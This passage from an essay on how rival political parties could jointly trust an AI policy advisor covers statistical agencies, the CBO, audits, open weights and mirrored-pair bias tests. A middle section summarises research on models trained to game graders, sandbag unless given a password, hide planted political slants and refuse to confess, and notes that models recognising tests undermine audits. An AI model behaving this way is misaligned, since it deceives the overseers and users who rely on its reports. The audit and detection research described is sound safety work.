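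The quality of the statistics did get worse, mostly for reasons other than manipulation. According to the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, response rates to federal household surveys fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year from 2013 to 2023. Mutikani reports that a shortage of resources made the BLS shrink its sample of consumer prices in 2025, and that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A 43-day government shutdown also prevented it from collecting data for the October 2025 unemployment rate, the first gap in the agency's history. By 2026, someone could therefore have had a good reason to trust the numbers less that was unrelated to manipulation.

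People can also lose confidence in future figures while still believing the existing ones. The day before the firing, a group of statistics experts published a report expressing confidence in federal data. They then amended it to warn that the president's actions "undermine trust in the future" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Polls differ on how much the public's trust fell. YouGov asked members of an opt-in panel whether they trusted the economic data reported by the federal government, for *Trust in Government Statistics* (2025) and again a year later. Two other series asked members of randomly recruited panels whether they tend to trust federal statistics. The polling firm SSRS asked in June (SSRS, 2025) and again in March (SSRS, 2026). The research organisation NORC asked in June and September 2025 for the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal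 Statistics* (2025).

| Poll | Dates compared | Democrats who trust | Republicans who trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2025, then February–March 2026 | 54%, then 22% | 55%, then 67% |
| SSRS | June 2025, then March 2026 | 57%, then 50% | 56%, then 53% |
| American Statistical Association | June 2025, then September 2025 | 69%, then 63% | 47%, then 46% |

In YouGov's polls, two parties that once agreed moved 45 points apart. In the SSRS polls they stayed close, and neither party's change in the NORC polls was statistically significant. Question wording may explain some of the difference. A question about data "reported by the federal government" can lead people to think of the president, while SSRS gave examples such as the population count.

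YouGov also asked about the BLS by name, and those answers moved much less. In March 2025, 33% of adults rated the agency trustworthy and 17% untrustworthy (YouGov, *Trust in Government Agencies*, 2025). In February 2026, the figures were 30% and 21% (YouGov, *Trust in Government Agencies*, 2026).

None of these polls isolates the effect of the firing, and some of the change is a familiar partisan reversal. During Biden's presidency, more Republicans than Democrats told YouGov that the government was undercounting unemployment. By early 2026, 62% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans thought so. *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that the gap between the parties is now much wider than in Trump's first term. An AI advisor run by a department under the president would probably gain and lose people's trust in the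 same way after each election, even if its answers stayed the same.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the economic cost of the lost trust using an index that counts newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty. The index rose by about 50% between the week before the firing and the week after. After removing the estimated effect of the job revisions and other news, they attributed a 9% rise to the firing, which they translated into about $20 billion in lost output, or roughly $25 for each dollar of the agency's budget. The estimate is uncertain, since another reasonable way of counting the articles gave a rise of 33%, and co-author Groshen is a former BLS commissioner. But even a much smaller loss would be large compared with the agency's $704 million budget.

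### Argentina, Greece and Britain

In Argentina, political interference damaged the data itself. In early 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For years afterwards INDEC reported inflation of around 10%, while private economists and some provinces estimated 20% or more. The government fined consultants who published their own estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its figures. A new government took office in late 2015, suspended the index and started work on a new one. Argentines who stopped believing INDEC were right, and a campaign to restore their confidence without replacing the index would have misled them.

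Greece prosecuted a statistician whose figures were sound. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over the statistics office in 2010, after Greece had understated its deficits for years. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national income, and the European Union's statistical office accepted his figures. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit, and Greek courts dismissed the charge more than once. But in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the figures to the EU without first putting them to a vote of his agency's board.

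European rules make the head of a statistics office responsible for its methods and releases, partly so that nobody can negotiate the numbers. The Greek case is therefore a warning against letting a board of party representatives vote on an AI advisor's answers, though the board can reasonably vote on which questions to ask.

Britain's arrangements look more successful. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, answers to Parliament instead of a minister. In a 2023 survey by the National Centre for Social Research, 87% of those with an opinion said they trusted the ONS. Because only 13% didn't, any group that mostly distrusted the ONS could have made up at most about a quarter of those with an opinion. The public also seems able to trust a source while distrusting the politicians who quote it. 72% thought the ONS produced its statistics free from political interference, although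 68% disagreed that the government presents statistics honestly.

Confidence was lower for more politically sensitive statistics. The Jersey Evening Post reported from the same survey that 76% of respondents thought the census was free from interference, but only 56% thought so of employment statistics. The survey's figures exclude people who answered "don't know", which makes the ONS look more widely trusted than it was.

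People can also keep trusting an institution after its work gets worse. In October 2023, while interviewers were asking these questions, the ONS suspended its main employment estimates because too few people were answering the survey behind them. The problem was technical, and few members of the public would have heard of it. An AI advisor could likewise get worse after an update with few people noticing, and both parties could go on trusting it because nobody had accused it of bias.

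### The Congressional Budget Office as a model

Statistical agencies mostly measure what has already happened, while an AI advisor would also have to forecast what a bill will do. The Congressional Budget Office already does this for two hostile parties, and it is the closest existing example. Congress created it in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over his refusal to spend money that Congress had voted for. Legislators had depended heavily on the president's budget office for figures, and they wanted a source the president couldn't fire.

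The leaders of the two chambers jointly appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office for a four-year term, after hearing from both budget committees. The law requires them to ignore party affiliation. Either chamber can remove the director by a simple resolution, but neither has ever done so. When one party controls both chambers, it can choose the director alone, so protection against a partisan choice depends as much on custom as on law. The custom has held up fairly well. A Democratic Speaker and a Republican Senate leader appointed Phillip Swagel, who had worked in a Republican administration, in 2019, and he was reappointed in 2023 after control of each chamber had changed hands.

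The office checks its own forecasts and publishes the results. Its two-year economic forecasts have been about as accurate as those of the White House and of private forecasters, but it has made some large errors. In 2010 it expected about 21 million people to buy insurance through President Obama's new health exchanges in 2016, and only about half as many did. Early in 2021 it forecast inflation of around 2% for the year, and prices rose 7%. Most private forecasters missed that rise too. A forecaster with average accuracy could still make errors that mostly favour one party, but because the office publishes its errors, either party can look for such a pattern.

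Both parties attack the Congressional Budget Office when its estimates hurt their proposals. In 2014 Obama's economists disputed its estimate that a higher minimum wage would eliminate 500,000 jobs, and in 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders rejected its finding that a $15 minimum would increase the deficit. In 2017 the Trump White House attacked its estimate that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured, although the office's director, Keith Hall, was a Republican appointee. In 2025 the White House again accused the office of bias after it estimated that the president's tax bill would add trillions of dollars to deficits.

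Both parties still use the office's figures despite these attacks, partly because congressional budget rules give the figures a formal role. Each party also quotes the office against the other. In practice this is close to joint trust, although neither party would call it that. It suggests that an AI advisor should have a fixed place in a procedure, so that its use doesn't depend on whether the parties like it.

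The tax bill also exposed a weakness, which is that the majority could get a more favorable estimate by changing the baseline for comparison, without dismissing the director or altering a number. Against the usual baseline, the Senate's version would have added more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans chose a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue anyway, and against that one the bill reduced deficits. The office published both results.

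Two parties setting up an AI advisor could strengthen this model by requiring the minority leaders' consent to an appointment and a two-thirds vote for a dismissal, and by fixing the budget several years ahead. Vacancies would last longer, though, when the parties couldn't agree on a name. A career deputy ran the BLS for a year, which suggests that an agency can manage with an acting head, provided its rules specify in advance who that will be.

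### When one side defines neutrality

A government can also shape an advisor it doesn't run by setting conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", they must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

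The White House budget director set out how agencies should apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, published as Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every seller for:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
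- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more detail can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of its answers to matched political prompts. It can also ask about changes made to satisfy foreign governments. Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

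The government's case is stronger than the order's title suggests. Like any customer, the government is entitled to ask for accurate products, and some had been inaccurate. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Much of what Vought asks sellers to disclose would be useful to either political party.

Critics reply that the order lets one side decide what counts as ideology. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, along with ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, and names no conservative equivalent. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist it, arguing that the administration was using federal contracts to influence what chatbots say. The memo drops the order's list of ideas, but it sets no score that a neutral model must reach and leaves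 each agency to judge whether a seller has complied. A company that can't tell whether its model complies may well play safe by trying to please the administration that awards the contract.

The two principles might survive a change of government, but the parties probably wouldn't both trust the enforcement, whichever of them was in power. Suppose a Democratic president kept both principles word for word, named climate scepticism as the dogma to avoid, and let her own appointees judge compliance. Republicans would object for much the same reasons that Democrats object now. A neutrality rule for a shared advisor should be one that each party would accept even if its opponents applied it.

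### Losing the advisor altogether

In 2026 the US government showed that it could also take a model away. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, adds that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis describes this as a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on early government access to new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

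Whatever the reasons for that withdrawal, a university or bipartisan board that relied on one of those models would have lost its advisor for nearly three weeks, however good its own safeguards were. A faction in opposition would have to consider that the party in power could cut off the advisor in the same way just before an unwelcome judgment. Even export controls imposed for other reasons could help the side that gains from delay. The parties' agreement therefore needs to name a second model or let the operator keep a copy that it can run on its own machines. It also needs to say what happens to pending questions.

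## Choosing between open weights and an audited closed system

An operator can keep its own copy of a model only if the developer allows it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The companies behind the strongest models keep the weights private and sell access through an interface. Factions that want to look inside one of these closed systems have to rely on auditors, who get private access and report what they find.

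In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well as their weights. The Chinese model families Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen come as weights alone. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, comes with its data and code, and Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

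### What a suspicious faction would want to check

If the right suspected that an advisor leaned left on the minimum wage, it would want to know what data the developer trained the model on, how the developer rewarded its answers, what standing instructions the model receives before each question, and whether the model has a hidden aim. It would also want proof that the system in use today is the one that passed the tests.

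| What to check | Interface alone | Open weights | Weights, data and code | Private audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guesses based on the answers | Guesses, plus passages the model has memorised | Anyone can search all of it | Auditors can search what the company gives them |
| Training method | The company's own description | The company's own description | The full recipe, which a rich enough group could repeat | Company records and interviews with staff |
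| Standing instructions | Hidden unless the company publishes them | The operator writes them and both factions can read them | Same as with open weights | Auditors can read them |
| Hidden aims | Visible only if they affect the answers to test questions | More ways to probe, but no guarantee | The best chance, but no guarantee | Depends on the access |
| Whether the tested system is the one in use | Sudden changes in the answers are the only clue | Both factions can rerun the answers themselves | Same as with open weights | Auditors can check, and the factions take their word for it |

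Standing instructions are the easiest of these to change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and started publishing them. Users noticed the change because it was crude. An instruction to mention job losses before poverty would be much harder to detect from the answers.

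The training method is harder to see from outside. Developers shape a model's opinions partly by rewarding the answers that human or automated graders prefer, so graders who share the same politics could produce a slant that nobody intended. The weights contain the result but no record of who the graders were or what the company told them to look for, so even with an open-weight model, a faction would need the company's files to find out.

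### Why open weights do not settle the matter

A faction that downloads an open-weight model gets a long list of unlabeled numbers, 70 billion of them for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can link some patterns of activity inside a model to particular topics or attitudes, but nobody can inspect the numbers and certify that the model has no hidden preference. To test how well examiners do, researchers have planted hidden aims in models and asked other people to find them.

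Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the automated graders in its training would score highly, even when users would not want them. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know about this aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found it, while the fourth, which could use the model only through an interface, did not.

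One failure is weak evidence that access through an interface is not enough. The experiment also can't separate the value of the parameters from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. The data probably helped a lot, since it included documents describing the graders' quirks. A faction with an open-weight model usually has no such documents to search.

Examiners did much worse against opponents who were trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models. Two deliberately performed below their ability on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three did not, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the examiners.

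The examining team had the parameters and 160 hours, and it classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two deceptive models but missed the other, and it wrongly accused all three innocent ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, which is still slightly worse than guessing. The exercise involved only one team of examiners. Because their opponents could train the deception in directly, the result is better evidence about malicious developers, which are what a suspicious faction fears, than about slant that arises by accident. The false accusations also matter because a party could have used any of them as an excuse to reject an adverse judgment.

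Further training on a single correct answer exposed the cheats in one sense, because both cheating models then performed at full strength. This method requires being able to modify a copy of the model, which is a point in favour of open weights. But it may not work for political slant, because the factions would have to agree on what a correct answer is.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to the political case in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

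The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the models. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI write many different openings, which the examined model then continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. Tools that read the model's internal activity performed worse overall. On the models that hid their behaviour best, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chatting by more than about two percentage points.

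The bias against AI regulation shows how much the investigator's tools can matter. In one of the easier models, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool. That tool requires control over the exact text that goes into the model, but it doesn't read the parameters. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, while companies often withhold it from ordinary customers. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably find more, though someone planting a slant could use a current model too.

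These success rates determine how much a clean report should raise a faction's trust in an advisor. For example, a faction might think an advisor has a 0.3 chance of being honest and a 0.7 chance of being secretly biased, and its examiners might wrongly accuse an honest advisor 10% of the time.

| Chance of catching a real tilt | The faction's belief that the advisor is honest, after a clean report |
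|---|---|
| 22% | 0.33 |
| 58% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.89 |

The 10% false-alarm rate is a guess, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior. Real slants may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones. But if success rates are close to today's, a faction that distrusts an advisor should still distrust it after one clean report. Two clean reports, each with a 58% detection rate, would raise the faction's belief that the advisor is not slanted to 0.66, but only if the second team isn't prone to miss the same slants as the first.

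The prospects for easier inspection are mixed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so the reasoning they show is becoming weaker evidence of how they reached their answers. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that methods for reading a model's internals are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for this. It also warned that models that recognise a test and change their behaviour are already undermining some audits.

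### How two factions could choose and use an auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular independent audits of the leading AI companies. The plan covers safety and security but not political slant, though much of it would apply there too. It defines four levels of assurance and gives very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
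|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Level 1 is the best that auditors do today. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They call level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. This is a problem for a political advisor, because auditors at the first two levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and a suspicious faction rejects that assumption. Brundage and colleagues write that even level 3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very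 high. But auditing one advisor is a smaller job than auditing a whole company, so two factions might get a fairly thorough check with less work.

Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies pick their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. Two factions could borrow a method from commercial arbitration to choose an auditor. An outside body draws up a list of candidates, each side strikes out the names it can't accept and ranks the rest, and the candidate with the best combined ranking gets the job. The pool of candidates may be too small for this, since many AI experts hold shares in AI companies or used to work for them.

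Each faction could instead appoint its own team of examiners, with equal access to the system. A faction has more reason to believe a clean report from examiners it chose itself. A partisan team might raise false alarms, so an accusation should count only if the other team or a referee can reproduce the evidence.

Both teams should also have to prove that they can find a slant. Before the real audit, each faction's experts could secretly train a slanted copy of an open model, mix it with untouched copies, and give the set to the other faction's team. The results would supply the two numbers missing from the calculation above, which are how often the auditors catch a slanted model and how often they wrongly flag an untouched one.

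**What access the auditors need.** For a political advisor, I would put at least these on the list:

- control over the exact text that goes into the model, and permission to train a copy of it
- a searchable version of the training data
- the instructions that the company gave to its graders
- every standing instruction and content filter in the version on sale
- interviews with the staff who trained it

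The company must not see the auditors' questions, because it could train the model to answer them well. If the company refuses to give auditors access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The auditors' public report should give the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, but omit trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record, but give it no control over the conclusions. Both factions should get the report at the same time, as with the advisor's judgments. Otherwise, a team could leak one alarming result in the last week of a campaign.

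An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. For a shared advisor, the legislature is the natural funder, and it could pay for the audit from the same multi-year budget that funds the operator. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.14% of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual budget.

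### What each option costs

With a closed system, the company keeps its trade secrets, and the factions have to trust the auditor's account of what is inside. They may then argue about the auditor's honesty instead of the advisor's. They also depend on the company, which can retire the version they tested. A government can also order the company to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Open weights are hard to withdraw once both factions have downloaded them.

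Open weights are available to criminals as well as to legislators. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Developers also can't recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have copies. These risks are a strong reason not to make a company publish its most powerful model just so that politicians can inspect it, but they give little reason to avoid adopting a model that is already public, since criminals already have access to it.

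Open-weight models are also easy to alter. Sheshadri and colleagues made one version of their Russia-favoring Llama using 6,000 example conversations and a small add-on to the parameters. A website could run a similarly altered copy under the original name, and few visitors would notice. A faction that relies on an open-weight model therefore needs to check the copy that answers its questions.

Factions that choose open weights give up less capability than many people might expect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far back he had to go to find a publicly available closed model with the same benchmark score as an open-weight one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag had averaged four months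 since January 2026. Both measures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

An American party might refuse a Chinese model whatever its score, and it would have reasonable grounds, since examiners in AuditBench often failed to find a planted loyalty. Choosing Ergo instead of Kimi adds about three months to the lag. A six-month-old model can probably summarise wage surveys about as well as a new one, but for a hard forecast the factions should compare the two models' past accuracy before giving up the better one.

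### Proving that the tested version is the one answering

A clean audit is useless if the operator can quietly put another model in its place. The first safeguard is a cryptographic commitment, which works like this:

1. After the tests, the operator runs the model's file through a standard function that produces a short fingerprint. Changing one number anywhere in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly make a second file that matches.
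2. The operator publishes the fingerprint, along with fingerprints of the standing instructions, the software and the settings. If a file is secret and short enough to guess, the operator first adds a long string of random characters. Otherwise opponents could try likely wordings until one matched.
3. Later, anyone with access to a file can compute its fingerprint again. If it matches, nobody has changed the file.

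A cryptographic commitment to the model's weights shows that the weights file is unchanged, but not that the file produced a given answer. To check where an answer came from, the factions can rerun the question, use hardware that attests to which model ran, or ask for a mathematical proof that the answer came from the committed weights.

With open weights, the simplest way to check a published answer is to rerun the model. Each faction downloads the model, checks its fingerprint, and enters the same question, instructions and source documents. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change the wording, so it is safer to compare the probabilities the model assigns to each word of the published answer. With a closed system, only the auditor can run these checks.

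Rerunning a random sample of answers usually reveals whether an operator often substitutes a different model, but it is likely to miss a rare substitution. If the operator used a different model for 1% of answers, rerunning 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it did so for a single answer out of 1,000, on the question that mattered most, the chance would be only 30%. The factions should therefore rerun every judgment that affects a vote, which roughly doubles the computing needed for those answers.

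Hardware attestation makes the machine report what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it computes fingerprints of the software and model it loads, and the chip signs a statement containing them. The factions check the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compare the fingerprints with the published ones. This suits closed systems because the factions never need to see the parameters.

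The factions do have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. Someone with physical access to a server, such as its operator, could extract secret keys from it. In some cases these include the keys that sign the server's statements about what software it is running, which would let the attacker forge those statements. The machine would therefore need seals and cameras that both factions can check.

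Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The operator produces a mathematical proof that the model with the published fingerprint gave this answer to this question, and anyone can check it without learning the parameters. But these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which would otherwise take about a second. Methods have improved since then, but models have grown, and Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Such proofs are probably practical only for occasional important answers, if at all.

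The factions also need to save the documents the model retrieved, because an unchanged model can give a different answer when its web search returns different pages.

Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, an audit certificate names the model version, settings and form of access it covers, and it lapses or is downgraded when one of these changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should require a new audit. Two factions could set their own rule in advance, for example requiring a full retest for new parameters but only a rerun of past questions for a reworded instruction.

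The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If an update alters ten past answers and all ten move towards the same party, chance alone would produce that result in about one of every 500 such updates, assuming the changes are independent. The new answers might still be better than the old ones, so this is a reason to investigate before switching. The operator of an open-weight model can keep the old version running in the meantime, through an election if necessary. With a closed system, the company decides how long the old version stays available.

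### Equipment that inspectors and hosts built together

Nuclear inspectors also need proof about something they aren't allowed to see. A country that dismantles a warhead can't let foreign inspectors examine it, because the design is secret and spreading it would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing a measuring device that both could trust.

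*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a device that checks whether a sealed container holds the declared material. A detector records the gamma rays coming from the container, and software compares them with what the declared material should emit. The device then shows a green or red light and deletes the data. Inspectors see only the light, so they need strong reasons to trust the device. The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any component and could then take the original apart. A host that had tampered with a part could not know in advance whether inspectors would pick it.

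Rival factions could build a similar tool for a closed AI system. It would run both sides' test questions inside the company and release only the scores. Unlike the model, the testing software could be short enough for both sides' experts to read in full. Brundage and colleagues mention an early version, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried mutually protected tests on secure chips, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

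The two countries also tested their procedures in a mock inspection in 2009, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. Swapping roles helped each understand the other's problem, and is a good precedent for having factions hide slants for each other to find. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes a later exercise in which the hosts withheld building plans and container details for security reasons. This left the inspectors with an incomplete picture of the site, and they couldn't settle on a way to inspect it. A company that withholds its training records could leave auditors in the same position.

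The most important lesson is that the inspectors could follow a sealed object from room to room with high confidence, but they never managed to confirm that it had been a real weapon at the start. The two countries called this the initialization problem, and AI has it too. Fingerprints and attestation can prove that an advisor is the same one that passed the tests, but they can't show whether it already had a hidden slant when it was tested.

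By 2015 the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but its designers still described it as a research tool. Hoibraten (2011) wrote that the device is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it", and the designers had written its software in two programming languages to learn which version would be easier to verify. They had also come to distinguish trust from confidence, since two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would catch any cheating. Britain and Norway are allies, so they never had to test this on each other.

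### Which system for which use

A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a model's weights and letting auditors chosen by both factions examine the training data and records it keeps private. This would be the best arrangement for important judgments, but no leading developer is known to offer it to political parties.

For now, open weights are the better starting point for most political uses. Open models lag the best closed ones by a matter of months, and both factions can verify for themselves which model answered. An audit of a closed system can look deeper into how the developer trained it, but today's audits can't rule out the deliberate deception that a suspicious faction fears. A closed system makes most sense where the accuracy of its answers is easy to check afterwards, or where the best closed model is clearly more accurate.

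| Use | Which system | Proof of identity | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up checkable facts | Either, if it links to sources that both factions can open | A dated version | Slant in which facts it includes |
| Forecasts that events will soon settle | Whichever has the better record | A dated version, with answers published before the event | A good record may not carry over to other questions |
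| Likely effects of a bill, before a vote | Open weights, with instructions that both factions approve | Both factions rerun every answer | A slant from training that nobody has found |
| Judgments that trigger a hearing or another formal step | Open weights, plus an audit of the training data and records by two teams | Reruns, and a sealed machine with attestation | Skilled deception by the developer |
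| Rules for AI companies | Open-weight models from at least two competing developers | Both factions rerun every answer | Developers may share an interest in weak rules |
| Questions that involve secret documents | Open weights on an isolated machine | Attestation, with cleared examiners from both factions | The public has to take the examiners' word |

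## Writing the test questions together

A faction that rejects the tests gains little from proof that an advisor is the same one that passed them. The choice of questions can slant a test just as it can slant advice. If an advisor leans left on immigration and right on policing, a test made up mostly of immigration questions would make it appear to lean left overall, even if every question were fair.

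Developers can do more than choose the topics. They can train the model on their own questions and publish only the tests it did well on. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who proposed AI judges for prediction markets, argues in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that developers have commercial as well as ideological biases. He doesn't want the government to do the marking either, because it has its own political interests. (Hall advises Forum AI, a firm that builds independent tests, so he has an interest too.)

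A pass on a test written by the side an advisor may favor is also weak evidence that the advisor is honest, like a clean audit from auditors who seldom catch a slant. If an honest advisor would pass the left's test 95% of the time and a left-leaning one would pass 90% of the time, a pass would raise the belief of someone on the right that the advisor is honest from 30% to only about 31%. The right would learn more from its own test, but the left would have no reason to accept a failure on it, since the right could have written questions that an honest advisor would fail. Both sides need to help write the questions if both are to accept the result, whether the advisor passes or fails.

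### A procedure for two factions

The test is built from mirrored pairs of questions, which are identical except that the political side is reversed. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "flip tests" of this kind, in which testers swap only the organisation or ideology attached to a position.

For example, the advisor reads a summary of a study in which a higher minimum wage cut employment by 2%, and lists the study's weaknesses. The paired question describes the same study with the same sample, except that employment rose by 2%. An even-handed advisor should list the same weaknesses both times. It may have good reason to doubt the second result more, since the Congressional Budget Office's middle estimate is a loss of jobs, so the markers should judge only the weaknesses it lists and not how convinced it sounds.

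Two factions could build a test from such pairs as follows:

1. They agree on a list of topics and the number of pairs for each. Each faction drafts 250 mirrored pairs, and they exchange drafts at the same moment.
2. Before anyone sees an answer, they agree on a marking guide that defines a pass. It might require correct facts, sources that support them and an honest statement of uncertainty. Markers from both sides try it on practice answers and rewrite any rule they apply differently.
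3. Each faction strikes 50 of the other's pairs without having to give a reason. That leaves 200 from each side, or 400 in all.
4. For each remaining pair, both factions write down what a correct answer would contain. If they conflict, the pair gets the label "disputed", and the markers judge only whether the advisor describes the disagreement fairly and treats both halves alike.
5. A public lottery picks 100 pairs from each side for sealing. The factions publish a cryptographic commitment to these 200, so that neither can change a question later, and publish the other 200 in full.
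6. The advisor answers each half of a pair in a separate session. One marker from each faction marks every answer, with party names blacked out, and a referee they chose beforehand settles disagreements.
7. The factions publish the sealed questions with all the answers and marks. They also publish the advisor's answers to the 100 struck pairs, which don't count towards the score.

Publishing the sealed questions uses them up, so a new version of the advisor needs a new set.

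### What 200 sealed pairs can detect

A pair scores +1 if only the left-friendly half passes, −1 if only the right-friendly half passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. The average over all pairs is the left-friendly pass rate minus the right-friendly pass rate.

Suppose the two halves get different marks in 40 of the 200 sealed pairs, or 20%. If the advisor has no slant, each of those 40 is equally likely to favour either side. The standard error of the average is then √(0.2/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. A split of 26 to 14 gives a difference of 6 points, which chance could plausibly produce, but 27 to 13 gives 7 points, which is outside the margin.

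| Pairs tested | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 200 (the sealed set) | 6 points |
| 400 (sealed and public together) | 4 points |
| 1,900 | 2 points |

With 200 pairs, the factions would detect a true slant of 9 points about four times in five, but a slant of 3 points only about one time in six.

The test is much weaker on any single topic. If 20 of the sealed pairs concern immigration, about four will get different marks. Even an unbiased advisor would, by chance, favour the same side in all four one time in eight. So an advisor could pass the whole test and still be seriously slanted on the topic of next week's vote.

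Mirrored pairs also miss faults that affect both halves equally. An advisor that gets the same fact wrong in both halves shows no difference between the sides, so the factions need to publish its overall pass rate as well. An advisor that tells all users what they want to hear would also look even-handed. Forethought suggests catching this with pairs in which only the user's apparent opinion changes. An advisor that handles two-sided questions fairly may still choose its facts badly when answering an open question.

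### Parties that answer for themselves

No rival parties are known to have tested an AI system in this way, but some existing projects let opponents share the writing. The oldest discussed here is Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a website run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). Users say whether they agree with 38 political statements, and the site shows how closely their answers match each party's. According to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025), people used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election.

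The parties supply all their own answers and the reasons for them. According to *In use millions of times*, by 3pc, the agency that designed the site, young voters and experts draft 80 to 100 statements, drawing on public debates and party programmes. The parties answer them, and political scientists check the answers and ask a party to revise any that show discrepancies. The editors then keep 38 statements that cover a broad range of topics and divide the parties.

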